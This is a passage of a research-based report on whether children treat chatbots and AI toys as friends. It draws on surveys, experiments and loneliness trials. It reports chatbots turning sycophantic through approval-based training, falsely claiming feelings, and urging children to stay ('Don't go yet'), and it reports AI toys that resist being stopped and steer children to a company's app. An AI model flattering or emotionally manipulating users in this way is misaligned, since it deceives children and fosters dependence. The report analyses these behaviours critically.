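|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversations are at least as satisfying as those with friends | All US teenagers, 13–17 | 31% | Robb and Mann |
| They use or see an AI companion as a friend or best friend | All US teenagers, 13–17 | 9% | Robb and Mann |
| Talking to a chatbot is like talking to a friend | UK chatbot users, 9–17 | 35% | Internet Matters |
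| They talked to a chatbot because they wanted a friend | UK chatbot users, 9–17 | 6% | Internet Matters |
| They would describe a chatbot as like a friend | Chatbot users, 11–16 | 31% | Vodafone poll |
| A chatbot is a potential friend | US chatbot users, 13–17 | 46% of boys, 33% of girls | Bickham and colleagues |
| AI sometimes understands them better than most people do | US AI users, 9–17 | 11% | Common Sense Media |
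| They would take their feelings to a chatbot first | All US children, 9–17 | 5% | Common Sense Media |

The figures range from 5 to 46 per cent, probably mostly because the surveys asked different questions. About a third or more of users say that a chatbot is like a friend or could become one. Far fewer children say that they wanted a friend, have one in a chatbot or would turn to a chatbot first.

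### Comfort and advice

Many more children turn to chatbots for comfort or advice than call them friends. For *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed US teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025. The sample was 1,458, according to Scientific American. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 64 per cent had used a chatbot, 16 per cent had used one for casual conversation and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice. Many more had used one to search for information (57 per cent) or for schoolwork (54 per cent).

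The Italian figures are much higher. Save the Children's yearly atlas of childhood in Italy, *Senza filtri* (2025), includes a survey by the research company CSA. According to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, 41.8 per cent of 15- to 19-year-olds had asked AI for help when they felt sad, lonely or anxious. The Italian news agency LaPresse (2025) reports that 92.5 per cent of the adolescents used AI tools and 30.9 per cent used them every day or almost every day.

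Italian adolescents are not necessarily three times as attached to chatbots as American ones. The Italians surveyed were older on average, and more of them used AI. Someone who once typed "how do I calm down before an exam" could truthfully say yes to the Italian question, but might not consider that emotional support. Still, 41.8 per cent is high, and the figure made news in Italy a year before Leo spoke. People could easily misremember it as a figure about friends.

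UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, announced in June 2026 that more than two million children in ten countries ask AI for advice on personal problems. That is about 10 per cent of the children in those countries, according to Zazoom's *2 mln di bambini in 10 paesi usano l’AI per chiedere consigli* (2026), though children can ask a chatbot for advice without seeing it as a friend.

Adults also treat chatbots as friends. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27 per cent of US adult internet users have social or emotional exchanges with AI, and that a third of those consider it a friend. That is about 9 per cent of adult internet users, the same as Robb and Mann's figure for teenagers. The match may be a coincidence because the questions differed, but it suggests that children are not unusually prone to making friends with chatbots. In Pew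 Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), only 4 per cent of US adults said they used chatbots for companionship, so the wording of the question matters for adults as well.

### Children under thirteen

Leo wrote his letter for a paper whose readers are probably of primary-school age, but most of this research covers only children aged thirteen and over. Common Sense Media's 2026 survey and the Internet Matters survey included children as young as nine. Internet Matters also cites Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which found that half of UK children aged 8 to 17 had used AI tools such as ChatGPT.

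In both the American and the British survey, 58 per cent of children aged nine to twelve had used a chatbot, even though most of the services set a minimum age of thirteen. Most of the British children had tried general-purpose assistants, chiefly ChatGPT. Only 9 per cent had tried Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented or famous characters.

Younger children seem less inclined to confide in AI. Common Sense Media found that 29 per cent of AI users aged 9 to 12 had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 39 per cent of those aged 13 to 15 and 48 per cent of those aged 16 and 17. Since 81 per cent of the youngest group used AI, a little under a quarter of all American children aged 9 to 12 had done so at least once. That figure would include a child who had asked a single question about a quarrel at school.

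No separate figure seems to exist for how many young children see chatbots as friends, and the evidence from teenagers is mixed on whether the share would be lower at younger ages. Robb and Mann found that 27 per cent of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted an AI companion's advice "quite a bit" or completely, compared with 20 per cent of older teenagers. Fewer nine-year-olds than teenagers may talk to chatbots about themselves, but if trust keeps rising as age falls, those who do may be readier to believe in the friendship. This is a guess that can't be tested with the surveys.

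These surveys have no data on children under eight. Four-year-olds can't fill in a questionnaire, so researchers would have to observe them or ask their parents. Young children may also use AI through a toy rather than an app. Toymakers sell soft toys and small robots that talk using a language model, some of them for children as young as three. In its 2026 survey, Common Sense Media defined AI for the children by listing chatbots, search summaries, image generators, learning tools and writing assistants, but not toys, so a child who talks to an AI toy every night might well answer that she has never used AI.

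The gap matters more for Leo's remark in Acilia than for his letter. The letter gave no number, and one could share its concern about seven-year-olds as a precaution, without knowing how many already believe a chatbot is their best friend. But nobody can yet say that the belief is common among children of the age he was writing for.

### Lonely and vulnerable children

Children who already have difficulties are the most likely to report friend-like ties with chatbots. Internet Matters classed children as vulnerable if they had special educational needs support, a formal plan for such support, or a physical or mental health condition that requires professional help. Half of the vulnerable chatbot users said that talking to a chatbot was like talking to a friend, compared with 31 per cent of other users. Vulnerable users were also more likely to say they used chatbots because they wanted a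 friend (16 per cent against 4) or because they had no one else to speak to (23 per cent against 9).

These percentages rest on only 133 vulnerable users, and the category includes both a dyslexic child with many friends and a severely depressed one, so the figures can't show whether disability itself makes a difference. Sixteen per cent of the 133 is about 21 children, and 4 per cent of the 499 other users is about 20, so roughly half the children who went to a chatbot for a friend were not vulnerable by this definition.

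Common Sense Media found a similar pattern in the United States. Among AI users who find it hard to make friends, 22 per cent said that AI sometimes understands them better than most people do, compared with 8 per cent of those who make friends easily. Fourteen per cent of children who often feel lonely said they would take their feelings to a chatbot first, compared with 3 per cent of those who hardly ever feel lonely. Among children who rated their happiness at six out of ten or lower, the figure was 16 per cent. Most children in these groups would still turn to a person. A single survey can't show whether loneliness leads children to chatbots or chatbots make them lonelier.

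Sex and country also matter, though less consistently. Bickham and colleagues found that American boys were more likely than girls to see a potential friend in a chatbot, but in Robb and Mann's survey boys were slightly less likely than girls to have tried an AI companion. About 30 per cent of the American teenagers in the Boston survey and 34 per cent of the Brazilians often used chatbots to socialise, compared with 13 per cent of the French. Because countries differ this much, an American percentage may not hold for Italy.

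### What children's answers can't show

None of these surveys separates children who believe in the friendship from those who are playing or lack a better word than "friend". Internet Matters came closer in its discussions with 27 regular users aged 13 to 17. One 14-year-old boy said that "it's not a game to me", because a chatbot can sometimes feel like a real person and a friend. Another remark, also from a 14-year-old boy, was that "not everything has to be exactly real". The first sounds like the belief Leo fears and the second like a boy who knows what he is talking to and doesn't mind, but both might have agreed on a questionnaire that talking to a chatbot is like talking to a friend.

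The surveys also go out of date quickly. Use of ChatGPT among British children rose from 23 to 43 per cent in the eighteen months before Internet Matters published its report. Robb and Mann's figure of 9 per cent dates from spring 2025, and that share could have grown considerably by the time Leo spoke. Common Sense Media's 2026 survey can't show whether it did, because its published questions about personal use cover feelings, advice and understanding but not friendship.

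A better survey would ask children to name their closest friends before mentioning AI, and count how many named a chatbot. It would then ask those children whether they thought the chatbot cared about them. The percentage might be small, but it would measure what Leo warned about.

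## Why a child may take a chatbot for a friend

If Leo is right about friendship, a child who believes that a chatbot cares about her is mistaken, but she probably read it in one of the chatbot's messages. Ordinary steps in building a chatbot lead it to produce such messages, and children read them with their own ideas about what can think and feel.

### How training produces flattery

Much of a chatbot's warmth comes from its training on human writing, in which people often console each other. In that writing, "nobody sat with me at lunch" is likely to be followed by something like "I'm so sorry", so a chatbot can give a child that reply without anyone having planned it.

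Engineers then train the model on people's approval. In a common method, people read two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Engineers use many of these choices to train a second model to predict how much people would like a given reply, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. This mostly improves the chatbot, because people prefer replies that are polite, patient and useful. But people also like being agreed with. If they choose the reply that takes their side a little more often than it deserves, the training also reinforces taking their side, and the chatbot becomes sycophantic.

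A company can make a chatbot flatter its users without meaning to. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users too heavily. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up ratings. A nine-year-old might well have enjoyed the flattery that adults found ridiculous.

### A name, a character and a memory

A company also writes instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. A few lines can give it a name, a home and a manner of speaking. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025) describes a storytelling experiment that turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into Fluffo, a red panda from the nearby mountains who greeted each child by name.

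Children can also design a character to talk to. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 76 children aged 7 to 9 each chose a familiar toy, answered questions such as what its job was, adjusted its voice and then talked with the character they had made. Most of them designed a kind toy with a supportive role, much as a company might.

A chatbot can use saved notes to ask a child how her spelling test went. On the screen, the question looks the same as one from a classmate who has thought about her, though it may only show that the software saved a note. The chatbot also answers at eleven at night and doesn't get bored when she describes the same quarrel for the fifth time.

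*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies published between 2022 and 2025 to identify which features lead children to treat chatbots as human. These features included a human-like character (19 studies), supportive companionship (16) and help adapted to the child (14). In ten studies, children treated non-human characters, including an emu, a tree and a lagoon, as human. Making a chatbot look like a machine may therefore do little to stop a child from treating it as a person. However, these counts don't measure how strongly each feature affects children, and most of the studies were too short to show whether the effect lasts.

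### One message and two replies

Suppose nine-year-old Nora tells a chatbot that her best friend Ada sat with someone else at lunch. A company could set up the same model to answer her warmly or plainly.

| Feature | Warm reply | Plain reply | What the warm wording does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to feelings | "I missed you all weekend!" | "I'm a program, so I wasn't waiting for you." | Makes Nora think her absence mattered |
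| Sympathy | "Oh no, now I'm sad too." | "Most people feel hurt when a friend does that." | Suggests that the chatbot shares her feelings |
| Agreement | "Ada was mean, and you did nothing wrong." | "I only have your side, so I can't tell why she did it." | Pleases Nora and puts Ada in the wrong |
| Memory | "She forgot your birthday too. I remember!" | "A saved note mentions that she forgot your birthday in May." | Makes the chatbot seem to have shared Nora's life |
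| Availability | "You'll always have me." | "The app is here tomorrow, but your dad knows Ada." | Promises more loyalty than a classmate could |
| Prolonging use | "Don't go yet. Tell me everything!" | "You could ask Ada about it tomorrow. Good night." | Keeps Nora in the app |

The chatbot uses the same memory for both replies and is available at any hour, so a company can offer both features without pretending that the chatbot has feelings. The plain reply is more honest and directs Nora back to Ada and her father, but it is less comforting, and she might close the app feeling no better.

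### What young people and their parents prefer

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested a similar contrast on 284 parent-child pairs in the United States, with children aged 11 to 15. Parents and children each read two conversations, in random order, about a pupil whose ideas for a group project had been ignored by classmates. The researchers generated both conversations with GPT-4.5 and kept them almost equal in length. In the "relational" conversation, the chatbot claims to care and promises to always be there to listen. In the "transparent" one, it explains that AI has no feelings and describes what usually helps.

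Of the children who chose one chatbot or liked both equally, 67 per cent preferred the relational one, 14 per cent preferred the transparent one and 19 per cent had no preference. If the 27 children who didn't want to talk to either and the four who were unsure are included, the share who preferred the relational chatbot falls to about 60 per cent. Parents were more cautious, but 53 per cent of those who gave a usable answer chose the relational chatbot for their child. In his letter, Leo relies on adults to correct a child's belief that a chatbot is a friend, but many of these parents preferred a chatbot that would encourage that belief.

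The children also rated each chatbot on scales from one to five. The relational chatbot scored higher than the transparent one for emotional closeness (3.6 against 2.8), trust (3.95 against 3.64) and seeming human (4.0 against 3.3). The difference in helpfulness was small enough to be due to chance.

Parents of children who preferred the relational chatbot reported weaker family relationships than parents of those who preferred the transparent one. The children themselves also reported more stress and anxiety. The gaps in family relationships and anxiety were moderate, at a little over half a standard deviation. Lonely and anxious children may be more drawn to this style, as surveys of who confides in chatbots also suggest. But the children who preferred it were fairly close to the norm on both measures on average, so it appeals to many ordinary children too.

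The experiment can't show what months of use would do, because the children only read conversations. The two chatbots also differed in more than honesty. The relational one praised the pupil and wrote as "I", whereas the transparent one referred to research and called itself "AI". The children may have liked the warmth and not cared about the claim to feelings. Kim and colleagues didn't test a chatbot that was just as warm but admitted to being a program, so they couldn't measure the two effects separately.

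### What children think a talking machine is

Five-year-olds can usually tell what is alive, but robots confuse them. In *Preschoolers’ anthropomorphizing of robots*, 93 per cent of five-year-olds correctly said that animals are alive and 84 per cent that ordinary objects are not, but their answers about two robots were no better than chance. Three-year-olds did no better than chance on the robots or the objects. The three-year-olds in *Between living and nonliving* were more consistent, and believed that humanoid robots were alive. Four- and five-year-olds in the same study denied that the robots had biological properties but still said they had psychological ones.

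Older children often make a similar distinction between body and mind. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (Andries and Robertson, 2023) describes earlier research in which children accepted that voice assistants are not alive and can't breathe, but considered them intelligent and able to form friendships. A child can therefore tell a parent that a chatbot isn't alive and still think it could be her friend.

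In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), Langer, Martinez and colleagues showed 37 children aged 6 to 10 a "SmartBot" that wrote stories and made pictures. All but two said it was not alive, but 18 thought it could think for itself. Eight thought it had feelings, and eight thought it always gave correct information, which are the two beliefs that Leo fears most. If these answers are typical, about one in five children of this age holds each of those two beliefs.

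The children may not be typical, because the sample was small and mostly well off. They also answered the same questions about a human teacher, Ms. Shelby, and credited her with only about half of four properties that included being alive and having feelings. Six-year-olds surely know that teachers are alive, so some of them may have treated her as a character in a game. If so, their answers about the SmartBot are also hard to interpret.

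After telling stories with a red panda chatbot called Fluffo, with a parent and with both together, 23 children aged five and six answered questions about what each partner could do. They credited their parents with more of a mind overall, but gave Fluffo fairly high scores for perceiving and knowing things. They were partly right, since a microphone picked up their words and the program used them in the story. Thinking that Fluffo can hear is a much smaller mistake than thinking that it will be sad when the child leaves.

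Age and loneliness probably both matter. Among the 11- to 15-year-olds in the American experiment, younger children tended to trust the relational chatbot more, though the correlation was weak (−0.15). According to a theory that the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed in 2007, people see human traits in things because they know human behaviour best, want to predict what the thing will do, and want company. All three reasons can apply to a child using a chatbot, because it writes like a person, its workings are hidden, and it answers when nobody else is around.

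### Toys that answer back

The toy company Curio sells three AI toys that a child can hug, Grem, Grok and Gabbo. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toys that listen, talk, and play* that all three have the same core conversational abilities, but Curio markets Grem as a wise companion, Grok as a fearless rocket and Gabbo as a robot for creative play. Mattel, the larger company that makes Barbie dolls, announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025, and an opinion piece in the National Catholic Reporter then warned of a "Chatbot Barbie".

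On 13 March 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge published research in which they filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, an AI toy, at children's centres in London. Children hugged and kissed the toy and told it that they loved it, according to the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), from the university's Centre for Human-Inspired AI, describes the work as the first systematic study of AI toys and children's early development.

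Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautioned that this might be imagination. Children also kiss teddy bears, and people don't take that as a sign that they are deceived. Unlike a teddy bear, however, an AI toy can claim to be a child's friend. Goodacre said that these toys often do, and that the children who hear it have only begun to work out what a friend is.

Gabbo often failed to respond as a friend would. When a five-year-old told it "I love you", it answered with a reminder to follow "the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard and replied that it was a "happy little bot". When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject.

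A chatbot can sound caring and still miss what a child means, a failure that Nomisha Kurian, a researcher on child wellbeing, calls the "empathy gap". In the University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an ‘empathy gap’*, Kurian argues that when a chatbot sounds human, it is "very hard" for a child to recognise that it may be unable to form a proper emotional bond.

Kurian's cases are better evidence about chatbots than about children. In several of them, adults posed as teenagers, and another involved an older version of Amazon's Alexa that did not use a large language model. The study also cites research in which children disclosed more about their mental health to a friendly-looking robot than to an adult. The children need not have thought the robot cared about them. A child who has done something wrong may prefer talking to a robot simply because it can't tell them off.

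### Whether companies build in dependence

On 22 June 2026, at a summer camp in the Vatican, a boy named Federico told Leo that the children had great fun there without phones, but that at home they found it almost impossible to leave their screens and feared losing sight of their real friends. In the Italian transcript published by the Vatican (2026), Leo advised the older children to watch out for "a kind of dependence" built into apps *di proposito*, "on purpose". He suggested limits, such as not looking at the phone after a certain hour.

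Leo was talking about phone apps in general and didn't mention chatbots. Research on AI toys supports part of his remark. Dangol and colleagues watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with Curio's toys in October 2025. The toys were hard to stop. One boy told his toy to "go to bed", but it kept offering things to do because it recognised only the phrase "go to sleep". He complained afterwards that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". When children asked for music, the toy sometimes sent them to the company's mobile app, which two boys called "advertising". The researchers also cite independent tests in which AI toys sometimes encouraged children to continue instead of letting them stop.

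But poor engineering explains the trouble with "go to bed" at least as well as a plan to make children dependent does. The toys also weren't very good at keeping the children's affection. Some children called them "ugly" or "dumb", and one girl joked about throwing hers into the ocean. A company trying to make five-year-olds dependent would also be unlikely to have a toy answer "I love you" by referring to its guidelines.

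A better argument for Leo's view is that companies selling subscriptions or advertising generally earn more when users keep coming back. Suppose a company tests two ways for its chatbot to end a conversation and keeps the one that leads to more time in the app. If that one is "Don't go yet," the chatbot will keep saying it, even if nobody at the company decided to make children dependent. Training a chatbot on people's approval can produce flattery in much the same way.

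The hardest part of Leo's remark to establish is that companies create this dependence "on purpose", because that would take evidence of what their managers knew and chose. The National Catholic Reporter piece quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on devices that will "get to know you over your life". The quote shows that he wanted the devices to remember their users, but it isn't evidence that he wanted users to be unable to stop. Leo's advice to set limits is sensible whether or not companies intend the dependence.

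A drawing exercise in the toy study suggests how friendship and selling could mix. The researchers invented a story in which a toy forgets a child's friends and then asks for a paid subscription to extend its memory. No toy in the study did this. One girl completed the story by accepting the toy's excuse and haggling over the price, $4.99 a month, with the toy rather than with the company that would have set it.

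### Knowing that it is a program

Many children who talk to a chatbot as if it were a person know that it isn't one. Jayathilake and Ma found this in eight of the studies they reviewed and call it "dual consciousness". A child may correctly explain that people programmed the chatbot and then ask whether it feels happy. Jayathilake and Ma interpret this as a willing suspension of disbelief rather than confusion. That seems right for many children, since children also ask puppets how they are. One girl in the toy study hugged her toy after it named its favourite number, while a boy in another group dismissed his as "fake".

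The reviewers argue that children under about seven, who need this double view most, largely lack it. But they also report some signs of it at that age, and few of the studies covered children under six. They may have concluded that young children lack this understanding only because there is little research on them.

Knowing that a chatbot has no feelings seems to weaken children's attachment to it somewhat, but doesn't remove it. The children in the American experiment felt less close to the chatbot that said it had no feelings, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which such disclosures reduced closeness and trust even among young children. *Exploring children's exposure to voice assistants* describes an experiment in which researchers taught children that a robot lacked human psychological capacities, and the children still placed it somewhere between a person and a computer.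 According to *The robot that stayed*, school-age children often recognise that a robot is a machine but may still care about its wellbeing.

Make-believe may also lead to attachment. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) cites research in which some teenagers' playful or creative use of companion chatbots developed into strong attachment and overuse. A teenager who invents a character for fun presumably knows that it is invented. Her attachment may depend less on what she believes about the chatbot than on how often and how kindly it answers her. If so, explaining how it works would correct her belief without much reducing the time she spends with it.

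The children who designed their own talking toys had written the toy's character and could change it at any time. Yet in conversation they most often asked the toy who it was and what it knew. When it got something wrong, they usually corrected it, kept trying and tested it again, and few went back to change the settings. Typing a correction may have been quicker, but they would also have corrected a person in conversation.

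## Whether chatbots weaken the capacity for relationships

In his letter, Leo warns that taking a chatbot for a best friend dulls a child's "capacity for relationships". This prediction could be wrong even if he is right about what a friend is. A girl might mistakenly believe her chatbot is a friend and still get on well with everyone at school.

### What researchers could measure

The phrase is broad, but researchers could observe at least four parts of this capacity in children:

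- **Reading other people's feelings.** A researcher can show a child a short film and ask how the boy whom nobody picked for the team feels, and why.
- **Handling disagreement.** Two children get one set of paints, and an observer notes whether they share, bargain or grab.
- **Making up after a quarrel.** Teachers can record who makes the first move and how long it takes.
- **Keeping friends.** A whole class can name their friends in September and again in June, and the researcher counts the pairs who chose each other both times.

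In ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), the researcher Thao Ha says that teenagers develop relationship skills through emotionally charged exchanges with friends, partners and family, which she calls "little building blocks". If a chatbot replaced many of these exchanges, a teenager might feel content but not learn much about relationships.

Loneliness is different from the capacity for relationships. Psychologists usually define it as the unpleasant feeling of having less company than one needs, and according to *The Role of Psychological Inflexibility in Adolescents' Loneliness*, adolescents who see their friends can still feel it. A sociable girl who has just moved to another city may be very lonely, while a boy who bullies his classmates may not be. Mood is an even weaker sign of the capacity because it can change within hours. But a short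 questionnaire is enough to measure loneliness or mood, and most studies of chatbots measure one or both.

### Displacement, practice and comfort

A chatbot could displace a child's relationships if she gives it time or trust that would otherwise go to other people. It could also help a child practice social skills, as when a shy boy rehearses asking to join a game and then asks the other children. Or it could comfort a child who has nobody to talk to, but leave her social skills unchanged.

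| Hypothesis | Time with other people | Social skills | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Falls | Weaken from lack of use | Rises over time |
| Practice | Rises | Improve | Falls once the child makes friends |
| Comfort | Stays about the same | Stay about the same | Falls, most of all in isolated children |

More than one of these can be true, even of the same child. A chatbot might comfort a boy in his first week at a new school, then months later be part of the reason he hasn't joined a club. Leo's warning depends on displacement, or something like it, being the usual result.

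### Two weeks without AI

The best test of displacement so far is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services.

People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This is a small effect, enough to make someone in the middle of the group less lonely than about 54 per cent of it. They also saw other people in person more often, by almost a fifth of a standard deviation, but their mood did not measurably change. In a further survey two weeks after the experiment, which 442 people answered, the difference in loneliness was slightly larger.

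Few of these people had been treating ChatGPT as a friend, and more than four in five used it mainly for productivity. Yet Zhao and colleagues report that about 8 per cent of the responses from the two-week group described turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for things, such as recipes, that they would otherwise have asked an AI for. If children behave similarly, a girl who asks a chatbot about fractions may lose a quarter of an hour with her father, even if she thinks of the chatbot as a calculator. Leo's sentence doesn't separate the harm of treating a chatbot as a friend from the harm of treating it as an oracle, and this result gives him some reason not to. It also suggests that correcting a child's belief about the chatbot would not prevent all of the harm.

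The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who had agreed to give up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel better. About a quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. The time people had spent with AI each day made no difference to how much their loneliness fell, which is unexpected if chatbots do harm by taking up people's time. People who had held an account for longer benefited more, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking other people.

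### When other people seem like hard work

A chatbot could also weaken relationships without taking any time from them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group. The fourth group had no chatbot.

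By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social contacts than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they had not spent less time with others. They seem to have started comparing their contacts with the chatbot. People with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while with the flattering chatbot the gap was 0.13 points.

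In a separate experiment, 592 people described a personal problem to either a flattering or a neutral chatbot and then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had used the flattering chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand.

This fits Leo's "world of mirrors" fairly well. If a chatbot has told a girl all week that she was right about a quarrel, her friend may seem less kind than before when she replies, "But you ignored me first," even though that is a normal thing for a friend to say.

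But Ibrahim and colleagues also tested something closer to a skill than satisfaction is. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or see that person's side less. The main result also compares two chatbots, so it is evidence against flattery rather than against chatbots in general. Less flattering chatbots may disappoint users, though. Of 500 people who tried all three styles, 55 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one.

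### How long comfort lasts

The best-known evidence that chatbots can comfort people comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by the marketing researcher Julian De Freitas and colleagues. They measured loneliness before and after people talked to an AI companion, once in a single session and once over a week. Loneliness fell after the sessions. It also fell gradually in the control group during the week, so the companion did not cause all of the improvement. To find out why people felt better, the researchers compared a caring companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simpler chatbot, and tested whether feeling heard explained the relief.

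A longer trial was less encouraging. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another student they didn't know, chat with a chatbot called "Sam" that was designed to be an ideally supportive friend, or write one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9 per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it.

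The two results are compatible if the comfort is real but short-lived. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt around the time of a conversation, whereas Li and colleagues compared loneliness before the trial and after two weeks. A child who cheers up for an evening has gained something, though she may be just as lonely at the end of the month.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners but didn't reduce loneliness. The students were more likely to return sympathy to a person than to Sam, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. The psychologist Nicholas Epley's explanation, given to Fortune (2026), is that talking with a chatbot doesn't give people the sense that another person knows them. If Li is right, a child who confides mainly in a chatbot learns to receive sympathy but gets little practice in offering it.

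Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found neither comfort nor harm overall. They assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a popular AI companion, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The groups did not differ in loneliness or in "social health", which covers feelings of belonging and satisfaction with shared activities. But only 155 people finished, and a trial of that size would probably miss an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

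Chatbot users who saw Replika as more human reported that it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. This counts against Leo's view that people are harmed when they mistake a machine for a person. But these were the users' own impressions, and their social health scores did not support them.

The effects may differ for people with nobody else to talk to. Li's colleague Elizabeth Dunn pointed out that university students are surrounded by possible friends, and she thought AI companions might be more valuable to isolated older people. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, fits her suggestion. People who used AI for company were less lonely, and the difference was larger among those with little human contact. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable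 Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. Neither finding comes from an experiment, so it is plausible but unproven that AI companions comfort isolated people.

### Rehearsing for real conversations

The hypothesis that chatbots let people practise for human relationships is the most hopeful and the least tested. Nearly a fifth of American teenagers in the 2025 Common Sense Media survey used chatbots this way. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland interviewed 18 active users of AI companions, many of whom rehearsed difficult conversations, such as one with a supervisor at work. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites research in which some users gained social confidence while others risked becoming more isolated.

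None of the trials above tested whether people who rehearse a conversation with a chatbot handle the real one better. Researchers could test this fairly easily by letting half of a group of shy twelve-year-olds practise with a chatbot how to ask to join a game, and then watching both halves in the playground.

To be useful for practice, the chatbot would probably have to be a difficult partner. A boy who wants to learn how to apologise needs someone who might not forgive him at once, and a chatbot that accepts every apology would teach him that a first apology always works. A chatbot that objected and pretended to sulk during an exercise would be closer to a flight simulator than to a friend, and Leo's letter contains nothing against it.

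### Why heavy users are lonelier

In the most widely known trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to type or speak, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, people became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. These results are easy to misread because everyone used a chatbot, so either change could have come from something else, such as the season.

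People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. Emotional dependence means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed without it. Those who saw the chatbot as a friend also socialised a little less and were a little more dependent. These results fit Leo's warning, but they don't show that heavy use or seeing the chatbot as a friend caused the differences, because participants decided both for themselves rather than being assigned at random.

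In a hypothetical school of 200 pupils, 40 use a chatbot heavily by June. In a survey that month, half of the heavy users (20 of 40) are lonely, compared with one in eight of the other pupils (20 of 160). Two quite different histories could have produced these figures.

| What happened during the year | Group | Lonely in September | Lonely in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely pupils turned to the chatbot, which had no effect | 40 heavy users | 20 | 20 |
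| | 160 others | 20 | 20 |
| The chatbot made pupils lonely | 40 heavy users | 5 | 20 |
| | 160 others | 20 | 20 |

The June columns are identical, so someone who saw only the June survey could not tell whether the school should take the chatbot away or find the lonely pupils some company. A survey in September would help. But if 15 pupils had lost their best friends in November, become lonely and then started using the chatbot, the figures would still match the second history even though the chatbot had had no effect. Only a randomized trial reliably rules out this kind of explanation.

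*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 90 per cent of students who used chatbots were lonely, compared with 53 per cent of similar students. The gap could exist because lonely students turn to chatbots or because using chatbots makes students lonelier.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users over time, which narrows the possible explanations. It surveyed 1,182 users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with the chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being, as would be expected if chatbots displaced human company. But the study measured in-person time and later involvement in the same survey, so people with less company may simply have turned to the chatbots more. Nearly two thirds of the original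 group had also dropped out, and the effect on well-being through in-person contact was tiny.

Some evidence from younger people suggests that weak relationships come first and draw people to chatbots. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the 11- to 15-year-olds who preferred the affectionate chatbot had weaker relationships with other children and with their families. They had only read two short conversations, so the experiment can't have weakened these relationships. But more than half of all the children in it had already used companion apps, and that earlier use might have weakened them.

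The best evidence about minors over time comes from China. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a research review, describes a study in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. Distressed adolescents turned to AI to escape and to find company. If this holds elsewhere, a child's attachment to a chatbot is often a sign that something was already wrong, and adults who only took the chatbot away would leave the original problem untreated. However, the study measured mental health, and a teenager's friendships can deteriorate without her becoming depressed.

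### How little is known about children

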